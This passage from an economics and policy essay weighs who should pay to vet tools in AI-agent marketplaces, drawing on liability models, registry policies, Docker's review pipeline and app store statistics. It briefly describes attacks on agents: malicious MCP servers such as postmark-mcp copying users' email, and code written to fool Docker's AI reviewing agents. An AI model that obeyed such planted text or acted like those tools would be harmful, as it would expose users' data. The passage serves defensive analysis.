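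User ratings don't solve this. Lefouili and Madio write that ratings can make liability less necessary, but that sellers fake them and some buyers ignore them. Honest reviews can also mislead when users don't notice a theft. Someone who used postmark-mcp to send email could truthfully have given it five stars, because the email arrived.

The defenders can reply that most victims don't need to trace the harm to a tool themselves. Koi Security exposed postmark-mcp, and a single public report can reach every customer. Users who don't know which tool was at fault may blame the agent, which gives its maker more reason to vet, but not a registry that has no agent to sell. The defenders' best reply is that liability has the same weakness, because a victim who can't identify the harmful tool will struggle to win in court.

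Users also have trouble comparing marketplaces on safety. An operator can count the harmful tools it caught, but not the ones it missed. Anthropic's "Verified" and ClawHub's "Pass" are based on different checks, so users can't rank them. An operator that doubles its spending on review may therefore gain no customers. The same difficulty undermines Hermalin's argument, in which users pay more because they know what standard the operator enforces.

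Defenders of leaving vetting to the operators rely mainly on business customers. A large company can question an operator about its checks, run its own tests and take its contract elsewhere, and people at home benefit if they use the same directory. But Lefouili and Madio point out that the threat to leave isn't credible when a marketplace dominates or switching is costly. Shared formats such as MCP make switching easier, since a user who changes agents can often keep the same tools.

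Harm to outsiders is the hardest problem for this view. The emails that postmark-mcp copied also exposed information about the people its users were writing to, who had no subscription to cancel if they only received the emails. Lefouili and Madio observe that a platform doesn't take such losses into account when it decides how much to screen. If half of the harm falls on outsiders, an operator that bears 5% of its users' losses bears only 2.5% of the total, which is again too little to justify the $5 review.

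Defenders can say that many of these outsiders are clients of a company that uses the tool. The company has to answer to them, so it passes some of their complaints on to the operator. This argument applies better to a law firm's clients than to a hobbyist's friends. A defender could also accept that operators should be liable for harm to outsiders only, leaving users to rely on the market they chose. Such a rule would be hard to keep narrow, because a stolen mailbox contains messages from both users and outsiders.

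## The case for making operators liable for harmful tools

Marketplace operators have the least commercial reason to protect outsiders, such as the people who wrote to users of postmark-mcp. If a tool harms outsiders, its developer can't compensate them, and the operator owes them nothing, then no one who could have prevented the loss has to pay for it. Supporters of liability would make the operator pay at least whatever the developer doesn't.

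Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, trace the broad immunity of American platforms to judges' and lawmakers' beliefs that platforms had enough commercial reason to police bad actors and that liability would stifle innovation. They reply that much of the harm falls on people outside the platform's network, that many bad actors can't pay, that platforms can profit from bad actors' activity, and that software can now do much of the monitoring. On innovation, they cite a study of medical devices by the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, which found that high liability created demand for new technologies and that, on average, this outweighed its chilling effect. The finding supports the case for liability, but medical devices are very different from free software.

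### What an operator gains from a harmful tool

*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2025) works out when liability makes a platform safer and how much liability is best. Its model, set out with proofs in a 2024 version (Hua and Spier, 2024), has two kinds of developer. Harmful developers earn more from each interaction with a user than safe ones do, but the harm to the user is greater than what they earn. Developers know which kind they are, but the operator doesn't. The operator charges developers for each interaction and lets users join for free. It can keep harmful developers out by raising the price until they leave, or by paying for audits that detect and block them.

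Suppose a harmful interaction costs the user $20. The tool's developer earns $6 from it, pays the operator $2 and keeps $4. A safe interaction earns its developer $2, all of which goes to the operator. Five interactions in 100 are harmful, and no court can make the developers of harmful tools pay for the harm.

Raising the price above $2 would drive out the safe developers but not the harmful ones, who have $4 to spare, so the operator has to audit. Suppose catching a share *e* of harmful interactions costs 50*e*² dollars for each harmful interaction on the marketplace. Catching 10% then costs 50 cents, and catching 20% costs $2. The cost rises faster than the share caught because the operator catches the easy cases first.

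Without liability, the operator doesn't audit, because it loses a $2 fee on each interaction it blocks. If it owes $20 for every harmful interaction that gets through, blocking one saves it $18 after the lost fee. The operator audits until catching slightly more would cost as much as it saves. Auditing costs rise at a rate of 100*e*, where *e* is the share of harmful interactions caught, so the operator stops when 100*e* = 18, at which point it catches 18% of them.

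That is more than is ideal. Society loses $14 on a harmful interaction, because the user loses $20 while the developer and operator together gain $6. The best share to catch is therefore 14%, which is what an operator that owed $16 would catch.

| Operator owes, per harmful interaction | Share it catches | Society's loss plus auditing, per harmful interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | $14.00 |
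| $16 | 14% | $13.02 |
| $20 | 18% | $13.10 |

Full liability is too high because an operator ignores the $4 a developer loses when it is blocked. Hua and Spier's formula for the best liability subtracts that $4 from the harm the developer doesn't pay for, which gives a liability of $16.

Hua and Spier give everyone's gains equal weight, which makes sense when a careless developer's tool also does something useful. But if the developer's $4 comes from selling stolen passwords, most people wouldn't count it as a benefit to society. If it isn't subtracted, society's loss is $18, so full liability of $20 is exactly right.

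Even if the $4 does count, full liability leaves society only 8 cents worse off than the best rule, while no liability leaves it 98 cents worse off. Very low liability has no effect, because an operator that owes $2 or less still doesn't lose money on a harmful interaction and so has no reason to audit. An operator that bears 5% of the harm through lost business, or $1 here, won't look for harmful tools.

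### When the developer can pay

Now suppose a court can make the developer pay $5 of the $20. The developer would earn $6, pay $2 to the operator and $5 to the victim, and lose $1, so it never lists the tool. Operator liability is unnecessary here, even though the developer would have paid for only a quarter of the harm.

In this example, an operator with no liability may choose to keep the harmful developers when the amount they owe is just above the turning point of about $4. If they owe $4.05, a price of $2 drives them out, and the operator earns $190 from the 95 safe interactions. Cutting the price to $1.95 would keep everyone and earn it $195. If the operator owed as little as $1 for each harmful interaction, it would no longer gain by keeping the harmful developers. Once those developers owe $4.10 or more, the operator prefers to lose them even without liability.

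An established software company can pay far more than $4 in every $20, so the case for operator liability depends on developers whom no one can sue. Hua and Spier therefore propose residual liability, under which the operator pays some or all of what the developer doesn't. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) recommends a similar "subsidiary" liability, but only for significant harm. For minor harm, it would extend customers' rights to return the product, because compensation is costly to administer. That right would do little for someone whose password was stolen by a free skill, since there is no payment to refund.

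Hua and Spier also consider an application fee that the operator keeps even if it later blocks the developer. Suppose this fee comes to $2 per expected interaction and replaces the price. A harmful developer who would earn $6 if not blocked will still apply unless the operator blocks more than two-thirds of harmful tools, which brings expected earnings below $2. The operator also has to keep auditing after the harmful developers leave, or they would come back.

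Operator liability may make developers less careful when they can afford to compensate victims themselves. *Platform liability, product safety and optimal pricing* (Dawid, Kashefi and Muehlheusser, 2025), a preliminary paper, studies this in markets such as ride-hailing, where the platform sets the customer's price and pays the seller a fixed amount per sale. In its model, the seller decides whether to spend money on safety, victims always receive full compensation, and the law divides that cost between seller and platform.

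Suppose safety training costs a seller $10,000 and prevents $10 of expected harm per sale. A seller that is liable for all the harm will pay for the training if it expects at least 1,000 sales. If the platform is liable for half, the training saves the seller only $5 per sale, so the seller needs 2,000 sales to make it worthwhile. The platform may cut its price to bring in the extra customers, because a safer seller reduces the platform's liability. But the larger the platform's share of the liability, the deeper the cut has to be. At some point the platform charges the normal monopoly price instead and accepts the accidents.

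Dawid and colleagues conclude that the platform should bear either no liability or the largest share at which it still keeps its price low enough for the seller to invest in safety. In their numerical examples, that share is 41% when safety is fairly cheap and 13% when it costs more. When safety costs more still, the platform should bear no liability.

This result has little bearing on thieves. A developer with no assets pays nothing however the damages are divided, and a lower price would only lead more people to use the tool. The result could matter if an agent maker bundled outside tools into its subscription and paid their developers by use. Making the agent maker fully liable for a solvent developer's mistakes might then lead to more mistakes.

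### How far users can protect themselves

The $16 figure applies to a platform like a social network, where users can't refuse individual interactions with advertisers. In a shop, customers can decline to buy, so the operator has a reason to audit even if nobody can sue it, much as in Hermalin's model.

Hua and Spier find that the strength of this reason depends on how much of the harm customers take into account and whether they can see how hard the operator audits. Customers may ignore some of the harm because they underestimate it or because it falls on someone else. If customers can see the auditing and take a share *s* of the harm into account, the best liability in the example is 20 − 4/(1 − *s*) dollars, or zero once *s* reaches 80%.

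| Situation | Best operator liability |
|---|---|
| Users can't refuse individual interactions | $16 |
| Users can refuse, see the auditing and count half the harm | $12 |
| Users can refuse, see the auditing and count all the harm | None needed |
| Users can refuse and count all the harm, but can't see the auditing | About $15.80 |

In the third situation the operator catches 18% without any liability, already more than the best share. But if customers can't see the auditing, liability becomes almost as necessary as before. An operator that secretly audits less saves money immediately, while customers keep paying a price based on the auditing they expected. Sensible customers anticipate this and expect very little auditing, so the operator gains nothing by promising more.

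Most agent-tool marketplaces are closer to the last row than to the third. Users agree to install a tool, but not to each thing it does afterwards. A "Verified" label tells them little about how thoroughly anyone checked the tool. Many tools are free, so users' worries can't lower the price. Some of the harm also falls on outsiders, and users have little reason to take that into account.

Large companies can question an operator about its checks before buying, and they bear much of the harm themselves. Hua and Spier's argument therefore supports less liability toward business customers than toward people using an agent at home. Operators might reasonably be allowed to limit by contract what they owe business customers, as long as the limit doesn't apply to outsiders.

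### Strict liability or negligence

So far the operator has been under strict liability, meaning it owes damages however carefully it audits. Under a negligence rule, it would owe them only if it had taken less care than the law requires. If a court in the example required operators to catch 14% of harmful interactions, an operator would catch exactly 14%, because it would then owe no damages.

The main criticism of negligence is that courts can't observe effort well enough to apply it. A judge would have to know both that 14% was the right standard and whether the operator had met it. An operator can produce records showing that it scanned a skill, but a court would find it much harder to establish how likely the scan was to catch the problem.

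Strict liability avoids most of this. A court has to establish the harm, which tool caused it and how much the developer can pay, which Hua and Spier say courts do observe in practice. It doesn't need to know what auditing costs. If better scanners cut that cost to a fifth, the operator would catch 70% of harmful interactions instead of 14%, but the best liability would still be $16. The court does need to know what the developer kept to arrive at $16 instead of $20, but with the costs in the example, mistakenly setting liability at $20 would cost little.

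*Platform Liability Rules* (Hua and Spier, 2023) finds that both rules can lead platforms to take the right amount of care, but that they attract different numbers of users. The difference depends on whether users pay and on who gets hurt.

*Platform Safety* (2023), an early draft, explains the reasoning when the victims are users. Suppose the right level of care costs $1 per user and still leaves $3 of expected harm. If users are the only source of income, competition brings the price to $1 under a negligence rule, and users bear the $3 themselves. Under strict liability, the price is $4 and the platform compensates anyone it harms. Each user's total expected cost of joining is $4 under either rule.

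Now suppose advertisers pay the platform $5 per user. The platform charges users nothing under either rule, since it can't profitably pay people to join. Under negligence, users still bear $3 each in expected harm. Under strict liability, the platform compensates them for that harm, so more people join. This benefits society because each additional user brings in advertising revenue that exceeds the combined cost of care and harm.

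When the victims are outsiders, strict liability leads a platform that charges users to raise its price to cover damages that go to other people, so fewer users join than under negligence. If the service is free, the same number join under either rule.

When the victims are themselves subscribers to Claude or ChatGPT, then, the choice between the rules should have little effect on how many people sign up. Strict liability looks better suited to a free marketplace, but only if the operator has some other income to pay the damages. The platform in the early draft has advertisers, while ClawHub has donors, who don't give more each time someone installs a skill.

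Strict liability can also make users careless, for instance about giving an untested connector access to their whole mailbox. The usual remedy is to deny compensation to victims who didn't take reasonable care. With that exception, strict liability gives both sides the right incentives in the early draft, as long as income from advertisers and similar sources isn't too large. But the court must then judge the user's effort, which brings back part of the difficulty strict liability was meant to avoid.

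Either rule also works only if victims sue, and few would hire a lawyer over $20. Hua and Spier find that legal costs can justify either more liability or less. Larger awards may be necessary if costs deter victims from suing, but less liability, or none, may be better if the cases cost more than the extra safety is worth. The case for relying on lawsuits is therefore weakest for scattered small thefts and much stronger for the theft of a company's mailbox.

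### Why operators would still check too little together

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) makes a related argument about all companies that deploy AI agents. Agents can do more and more work cheaply, but checking that work still takes scarce human time. A company that checks carefully pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, because the tools, precedents and knowledge about what goes wrong that it creates also help others.

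In their model, each company increases its checking until a little more would cost as much as the company's share of the harm this would prevent. A planner who cared about everyone would count all of the harm. Each further bit of checking costs more than the last, so a company that bears only part of the harm checks less than it should. If costs rise with the square of effort, as in the auditing example, and each unit of effort prevents the same amount of harm, a company that bears 5% of the harm does 5% of the checking it should.

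As in Hermalin's model, the problem is worse when buyers can't tell careful work from careless work, because they won't pay extra for care. Catalini and colleagues recommend strict liability, compulsory insurance and audit records, all of which would make companies bear more of the harm.

The argument also applies to marketplaces, since an operator that finds and reports a malicious skill protects people who use other marketplaces and gets nothing for it. But the model has a weakness, because it uses a single number, the share a company bears, for both the damages the company pays and the benefit it gets from knowledge it creates. Liability can make an operator pay for all the harm it causes, but it doesn't reward the operator for protecting a rival's users.

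As a separate remedy, Catalini and colleagues want governments to pay for shared records of incidents and failures, and for independent researchers to test widely used systems. For agent tools, this could mean a public database of malicious skills that every operator could search. Liability would give operators a reason to use the database, but not to contribute to it. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how much checking companies do now.

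### Operators that can't pay

Liability also gives little incentive to an operator that is itself judgment-proof. If a small marketplace could pay only $2 of every $20 it owed, it would have no more reason to audit than if it owed nothing. A single large theft could easily cost ClawHub's users more money than the foundation behind it has.

Hua and Spier avoid this problem by assuming that the operator earns enough from interactions to cover the damages. In the example, the operator earns $2 on each interaction and could owe $20 on each harmful one, so the assumption holds only if fewer than 10% of interactions are harmful. It doesn't hold for a directory that charges developers nothing. Anthropic and OpenAI could pay damages out of subscription revenue, but a volunteer project would have to start charging, find a sponsor or close.

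Supporters of liability usually propose insurance to cover damages that an operator cannot pay. Catalini and colleagues propose that commercial agents above a certain level of autonomy should come with financial guarantees proportional to their scale and potential harm. Their proposal covers agents, but a law could require the same of marketplaces. Victims could then collect from an insurer.

Whether insurance also makes the marketplace safer depends on how the insurer sets the premium. Suppose an insurer takes over the operator's liability of $16 per harmful interaction. If the premium is the same however much the operator audits, the operator has no reason to audit. If the premium falls as auditing reduces the risk, catching 14% of harmful interactions saves the operator $2.24 per harmful interaction. The operator then keeps auditing, because it saves more than the 98 cents it spends on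 audits and the 28 cents it loses in fees combined.

The insurer now has to measure the operator's effort, which critics say courts can't do. Unlike a court, it can inspect a marketplace before anything goes wrong, plant test tools to see whether the scanner finds them, and refuse cover to an operator that won't open its records. Catalini and colleagues expect insurers to need this kind of live access because tables of past losses are little help in assessing software that changes so quickly.

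Insurers aren't ready to do this for everyone, however. Catalini and colleagues say insurers would first need standard incident reports and records that outsiders can audit, and that private insurers may be unable to cover the largest, system-wide losses. Agent tools could cause such losses, because insurers normally rely on customers' accidents happening at different times, and one bad update to a popular tool can harm every user on the same day. A cap on what operators owe would make cover easier to buy, but it would leave the worst losses with the victims.

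Some operators might accept liability without a law requiring it. Catalini and colleagues predict that companies will pay for plugin marketplaces that review security, maintain the plugins and take responsibility when one fails. So far, Anthropic and OpenAI have instead used their contracts to avoid liability, as Zennyo's model would predict.

Liable operators might also remove too many good tools. Hua and Spier point out that an operator loses its fee when it wrongly blocks a safe developer, so it already has a reason to avoid such mistakes. They find that accounting for these mistakes either leaves the best level of liability unchanged or raises it. This is a reasonable answer for a store that charges commission, but a free directory has no fee to lose, so the danger of over-removal remains there.

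A liable operator might instead take on less responsibility for what it lists. Hua and Spier mention that employers sometimes use subcontractors, over whom they have less control, to avoid liability for workers' mistakes. An operator could similarly stop reviewing tools and publish only an index, if courts treated indexes more leniently than curated directories. Exempting registries from liability would encourage operators to do this, but holding them liable would make the MCP Registry's maintainers pay for harm done by servers whose code they don't store, even though the index earns them nothing.

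## The case for open registries, with vetting paid for by those who use the tools

The maintainers of the MCP Registry treat it as a public list of available tools and who published them, which anyone can copy and build on. They don't try to decide which tools are good enough to use. Users who need a tool checked can then pay for as much checking as their risks justify.

### What the maintainers promise

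In Model Context Protocol's moderation policy, the maintainers advise users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". They remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work, but leave up servers that are buggy, duplicate others or have security holes. They should therefore remove an email server built to copy people's mail once someone reports it, but they can leave up one that exposes mail through carelessness.

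When the maintainers remove a server, they mark it "deleted" but normally leave its entry readable. The Model Context Protocol recommends that marketplaces keep their copies of this status current but doesn't require them to drop the server.

In their terms of use, the registry's maintainers take no responsibility for any listed server and urge users to evaluate each one themselves (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Publishers must accept that outsiders may scan their code, which matters because outsiders are supposed to do the checking.

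The registry mainly verifies who published a tool, and that check has had a gap. OSV's *CVE-2026-45781* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, reports that the registry skipped one of its ownership checks if the site storing the package was too busy to respond. A publisher could then list someone else's package under their own verified name. The entry rates the flaw as low severity, and the maintainers have fixed it.

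### Why they keep the registry open

One reason for users to pay for vetting is that the registry has too few people to do it. The April 2026 charter of the Model Context Protocol's registry group names four active members and schedules one half-hour working session a week. If each member spent every session reading the code of one server, the group would review about 200 servers a year. The charter also rules out ranking servers on users' behalf.

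Users also have different needs, as the maintainers argued when they launched the registry. A standard strict enough for a bank would exclude tools that are safe for a programmer trying out a weather server on a spare laptop. An open index also gives newcomers a place to start. A hobbyist can list an unofficial connector there for free, while Anthropic and OpenAI would turn it away.

At the launch, Model Context Protocol's maintainers said they also didn't want to displace existing marketplaces. One of those marketplaces belongs to PulseMCP, which employs one of the group's two leads, so the policy suits that company, but it suits its rivals just as well.

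Some of the division of labour began as a way to launch sooner. *MCP Community Begins Work on Official MCP Metaregistry* (Gooding, 2025) quotes Tadas Antanavicius, the PulseMCP lead, as "deferring" code scanning and defences against deceptive tool descriptions until after the registry's first version.

The maintainers leave such checks to sub-registries, which are marketplaces or private lists that republish the registry's entries in a shared format and can add to them. According to Model Context Protocol, agent programs should use these instead of the main registry. But Gooding also reports that Mahesh Murag of Anthropic looked forward to agents that search the registry and install a server on their own. Such an agent would bypass the marketplaces that the maintainers expect to do the checking.

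### Companies that keep their own lists

Large companies can already limit employees to company-approved tools. GitHub's *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview* (2025) compares a company's internal registry to a "recommended vendor list", which the company can make binding by changing one setting.

In August 2026 GitHub added lists of allowed and forbidden servers for Copilot, its coding assistant. GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) explains that a company can identify a remote server by its web address and a local one by the exact command that starts it. The company can also identify a server by name, but only for convenience, since an employee could rename a forbidden server. If Copilot can't verify a server's configuration, it blocks the server.

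The software only enforces the list, so someone still has to decide what belongs on it. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP03 Maintain approved tool registry with security assessments*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, describes a process in which a company examines what permissions each tool needs, where data goes and how the tool verifies users. The company then records the approved version and when the approval expires. Remote servers get a closer review because the company doesn't control them. AWS recommends several of its own paid services for the job, but a company would need people to do the reviews whichever software it bought.

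### Docker's reviewed catalogue

Some vendors curate tools to make their other products more useful. Docker is best known for containers, which package a program and limit what it can touch on the user's machine. It also runs a catalogue of MCP servers. Docker (2025) and Docker's *MCP Toolkit FAQs* describe how it handles a server that runs locally:

1. The developer proposes the server for Docker's list.
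2. Docker builds most servers itself from their source code. It ties each of these to one exact revision, using a digital fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered the code.
3. Every night, software looks for newer revisions and proposes an update for each server that has one.
4. Two AI agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, read the changes and rate their risk. A critical finding blocks the update, while a less serious one produces a warning or nothing.
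5. Docker's staff read the agents' reports and make the final decision.
6. The catalogue labels the server as coming from a known publisher or from the community.

Docker cites postmark-mcp as a reason for reviewing behaviour as well as known flaws. In this system, reviewers comparing two versions would see a change like the one in postmark-mcp as a single new line, which is easier to notice than one line in an unfamiliar program.

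The code under review may contain text written to fool the AI agents, so Docker runs them without internet access or passwords and doesn't let them alter the code. A fooled agent could still recommend a harmful update. Staff are meant to catch that, but Docker plans to let software approve most updates once it has tuned the ratings.

By December 2025 the agents had found several security mistakes but nothing malicious. Thieves may avoid a catalogue that reviews code, or the agents may have missed malicious code, and Docker's results don't show which. Pinning the revision also doesn't protect users of a remote server, because its developer can change the server without Docker's involvement.

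Docker presumably recovers the cost from customers who buy its other products. The AI models cost enough that staff start the reviews of outsiders' proposals by hand, so that an attacker can't use up the budget. Organisations can also distribute their own selection of approved servers, using Docker's catalogue as a starting point (Docker, *Custom MCP Catalogs and Profiles*, 2026).

### Scanning firms and certifiers

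Independent security firms sell security checks to companies and often publish research to attract customers. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* warns the public about a weakness in how programs use MCP and lists precautions anyone can take. OX's customers also get software that searches their own code for the weakness.

A security scan alone rarely establishes whether a tool is safe. Schipper (2026) ran a scanner over 74,101 servers and, in *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, calls scores a reason to look more closely. A company that buys a scan may therefore also have to pay someone to investigate what the scan flags.

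Other firms charge the developer. MCP Shield's *For Publishers* lists a premium certificate at $999 a year per server, which covers a review, weekly automated monitoring and evidence to show buyers. Docker sells a narrower assurance called "Verified Publisher" status, which publishers can pay for after its staff verify who they are. Docker still advises users to examine the particular package they download.

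### Why a certifier may reveal little

*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that a certifier with no competitors may earn the most by revealing only whether a product meets a minimum standard. An example with invented figures illustrates why.

Suppose 100 useful tools have values to buyers spread evenly between $0 and $100, and some other tools do more harm than good. Only the developers know which are which. If the certifier gives every useful tool the same "pass", buyers will pay the average value, $50, for any passing tool. They assume a tool without a pass is harmful and pay nothing for it. Even the developer of the best tool will pay almost $50 for a pass, so the certifier collects nearly $5,000.

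If the certifier published each tool's exact value instead, no developer would pay more than that value for the certificate. The most lucrative single fee would be $50, and only developers of the better half of the tools would pay it. That would bring in $2,500, half of what the vaguer certificate earns.

The certifier still has a reason to exclude harmful tools, because passing them would lower what buyers pay for the rest. A simple pass may be enough for a buyer who only wants to know whether a tool steals passwords. But a server that handles passwords carelessly may get the same pass as a well-built one, so its developer has little reason to improve it. *Strategic certification and provision of quality* (2001) finds that a certifier encourages better products, but quality stays below the level it would reach if buyers were fully informed.

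Lizzeri finds that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything. A rival might offer the developer of the $100 tool a certificate stating its exact value for $30. Once the developers of the best tools switch, the average value of tools with a plain pass falls, so the developers of the next best tools have a reason to switch too.

The model assumes that certifiers are honest and that their tests are accurate. It also fits free tools poorly, because many good ones have no certificate. Users therefore don't assume the worst about an uncertified tool, so certifiers can't charge the tool's developer much.

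### When the developer pays

MCP Shield tells developers to "pay for review work, not a guaranteed outcome". This is the right principle, but a certifier that follows it can lose money, because a developer who fails a review may not come back.

Suppose a developer will renew a $999 certificate for five years, but only if its server passes. Failing the server would cost the certifier $4,995 in fees. Passing a bad server would cost the certifier $200,000 in lost business if anyone found out, but with a 2% chance of exposure, the expected cost is only $4,000, so the certifier does better by passing it. If the chance were 3%, the expected cost would be $6,000, and the certifier would do better by failing it.

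Competition encourages certifiers to reveal more, but it can also make this conflict worse, because a developer whose tool fails vetting can look for a more lenient certifier. *Intermediaries Revisited* observes that legal scholars usually trust reputation to keep certifiers "nearly infallible", but have rarely studied how certification markets work outside credit rating.

Charging users removes most of this conflict, since they want to know if a tool is bad. But they have less reason to pay for information that anyone can read, so the certifier may have to keep its findings private.

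### Gaps between the layers

The registry's maintainers count on package registries upstream and marketplaces downstream to check tools, but neither is dependable. Postmark-mcp was available on npm, one of those package registries. A remote server may have no public package for an upstream registry to scan, which leaves all the checking to the marketplaces.

OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* reports that the firm submitted a malicious test server to 11 marketplaces, and nine accepted it without review. Only GitHub's managed registry blocked it. OX sells protection against such servers, so it benefits from an alarming result, but that interest does not easily explain nine acceptances out of 11.

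Other problems arise even when each layer does its own job. When someone deletes a GitHub account, anyone can claim the name after 90 days. A marketplace that still links to the old account will send users to whatever the new owner puts there. For *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) examined 67,057 servers in six public registries and found 212 listings open to this attack. Another 304 were at risk because their developers had renamed their accounts and left the old names free.

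The same problem affects web addresses. *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) describes an analysis of 5,095 server hostnames from three registries, including the official one. Over 2% no longer led anywhere, and some of those were for sale, so an attacker could buy one and impersonate its former server.

*When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) concludes that responsibility among the parties is "still unclear" and that marketplaces should audit servers before release and monitor them afterwards. Supporters of open registries can answer that dead links require much less than this. Software can find them cheaply without reviewing anyone's code, and a registry can hide them while staying open to every developer.

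### People who can't buy checks

An individual can rarely justify paying for a review. Zealynx's *MCP Security Audit* offers three days of a senior auditor's time for $1,500. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 2% of tools are harmful and a review catches 80% of them. A review then has a 1.6% chance of preventing a loss, so it is worth $1,500 only to someone who could lose more than $93,750. A law firm whose mailbox holds clients' secrets might have that much at stake. For a home user with $10,000 at stake, the expected benefit is $160.

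Together, ten such people would gain $1,600, enough to pay for the audit. But none of them has a reason to buy it alone, and each would prefer that the others pay.

Checking tools without help isn't a good substitute for paid vetting. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) cites user studies in which many people struggled to recognise malicious servers. The controls that companies use aren't designed for individuals. For example, GitHub says it enforces a private registry through the organisation that gives the user access to Copilot.

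The usual reply is that people at home can choose a marketplace that vets tools for them, such as Docker's catalogue or the directories run by Anthropic and OpenAI. This is sensible, but it leaves vetting to the operators, so these users' safety depends on whether the operators have enough reason to do it. Supporters of open registries can still say that a shared index makes it easier to start a competing marketplace, so users don't have to depend on a single gatekeeper.

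### Findings that stay private

A company that finds a harmful tool can protect itself by leaving the tool off its list, without telling anyone. If 1,000 companies each pay $1,500 to audit the same tool, they spend $1.5 million on information that one published audit could have given them all. Sub-registries can publish scan results alongside the registry's data, but they don't have to.

Supporters can point out that security firms publish some of their best findings for the publicity, as Koi Security did with postmark-mcp. Anyone can also report malware to the MCP Registry's maintainers, who can mark the server "deleted" for every marketplace to see. Reporting a confirmed case would take a company a few minutes and needn't reveal anything about its own systems. A company that only suspects a tool is malicious probably won't report it, because it gains nothing by doing so and may end up in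 a dispute with an innocent developer.

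## What review in commission-funded app stores costs and catches

A phone app store reviews each app once for all its users, so they don't each have to pay for the same audit. Apple's App Store and Google Play also take a commission on digital sales, usually 15% to 30% in Apple's case, which gives them an income that the agent-tool directories lack. If that income leads an operator to screen well, agent-tool marketplaces might benefit from charging a commission too.

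### What Apple's rejections count

According to its *2025 App Store Transparency Report*, Apple reviewed 9,100,620 submissions in 2025, or about 175,000 a week, and rejected 2,093,244 of them (23%). Apple can reject a submission on several grounds, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

| Section of Apple's rules | Examples of what it covers | Rejections citing it | Share of all rejections |
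|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Crashes, unfinished apps | 1,354,418 | 65% |
| Legal | Privacy, intellectual property | 495,673 | 24% |
| Design | Copycats, spam, apps that do almost nothing | 415,532 | 20% |
| Business | Payment rules | 283,820 | 14% |
| Safety | Pornography, users' posts, weak data security | 151,159 | 7% |

Most rejections are for apps that don't work properly. This fits Hermalin's model, which predicts that a store funded by commission will enforce a minimum quality because better apps sell more. But the reason may only be that faulty apps are more common than fraudulent ones.

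The safety figure is not a count of dangerous apps either, because it includes pornography and leaves out most privacy problems, which come under the legal section. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) reports over 443,000 submissions rejected for privacy violations, nearly three times the safety total.

None of these numbers measures how much harm review prevented. Apple counts submissions rather than apps, so if it rejects a thief's app nine times and approves it on the tenth try, the total rises by nine and users are no safer. Apple also approved 387,087 submissions after first rejecting them, and many of those probably came from honest developers who had fixed a fault.

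The rejection rate is also a poor guide to how strict Apple is. Apple's head of app review testified at trial that it rejected 40% of submissions in 2020, including 215,000 on privacy grounds, according to Courthouse News. By 2025 the overall rate had fallen to 23%, while privacy rejections had doubled. Apple may have become more lenient about some things, or developers may have learned the rules. Apple also says that AI programming tools have caused a surge in submissions, which could have changed the kinds of submissions it receives.

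### What got into the store

Removals are more informative, because an app has to be in the store before Apple can remove it. In 2025 Apple removed 90,608 apps for fraud, equal to about 4% of the 2.17 million apps it lists. Some may have been harmless apps from developers Apple expelled for other reasons, but the count also leaves out any fraudulent apps Apple hasn't found.

Apple says that nearly 59,000 of the apps it removed had changed after approval to commit financial fraud. A developer would submit, say, a puzzle or a calculator and turn it into something else once it had passed. If Apple counted all of these as fraud, they made up about two-thirds of its fraud removals. The developer of postmark-mcp used the same trick. It worked on Apple even though Apple, unlike a directory of remote servers, holds a copy of what it approved.

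Apple also terminated 193,035 developer accounts, all but 333 of them for fraud, and refused 138,000 applications to become a developer. It seldom reverses its decisions on appeal: it restored 499 of the 10,127 accounts whose owners appealed, and 423 apps after 26,305 appeals. Apple decides these appeals itself, so the low numbers could mean that it makes few mistakes or that it is reluctant to admit them.

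The $2.2 billion in Apple's headline is the company's estimate of the payment fraud it stopped, for instance by blocking stolen credit cards, so it is weak evidence about app review.

Nobody outside Apple can tell from this evidence how long the harmful apps were available or how much they harmed users. In April 2026 Apple removed Freecash, which MacRumors called a scam app, after it had harvested data from iPhones for months. Because one case proves little about two million apps, a useful study would closely examine a random sample of listed apps, or submit harmless test apps that behave like malicious ones, as OX Security did with agent-tool marketplaces.

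### Why Google Play's numbers fell

In 2025, Google blocked over 1.75 million apps that broke its policies, down 23% from the 2.28 million it reported for 2023. It also banned more than 80,000 developer accounts, down 76% from the 333,000 it reported for 2023.

Google says the numbers fell because verifying developers, requiring tests and checking apps before review have discouraged bad actors. But the numbers would also fall if Google had become worse at spotting harmful apps.

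Suppose thieves submit 1,000 harmful apps in one year, and the store blocks 900 and lets in 100. The next year it blocks only 450. The operator would publish that same figure whether users had become safer or much less safe. If deterrence halved the number of attempts, 50 harmful apps got in, half as many as the year before. If thieves made 1,000 attempts again, 550 got in.

The number of blocked apps may have fallen because honest developers now break fewer rules. Google gives them software that finds common problems, such as a broken link to a privacy policy, before they submit an app. Fixing these problems early reduces the number of blocked apps but has no effect on thieves.

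Thieves may also have moved outside the stores. In 2025 Google's scanner for Android phones found more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google Play. One year's figure isn't enough to tell whether anyone moved, but it does show how much harm a store's own statistics can miss. Statistics from agent-tool directories can miss harm in the same way, because users can bypass those directories too.

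### What Apple's reviewers were worth at trial

The best evidence on the quality of review comes from a lawsuit that Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, filed against Apple in 2020 over its control of iPhone apps and payments. Apple argued that it needed to be the only distributor to keep users safe, so both sides had to present evidence on what Apple's reviewers achieve.

Epic's security expert, James Mickens, testified that review adds "minimal additional security benefits" to those the phone's operating system provides, according to Courthouse News. The operating system keeps each app in a sandbox, so an app can't read the user's photos or contacts without permission.

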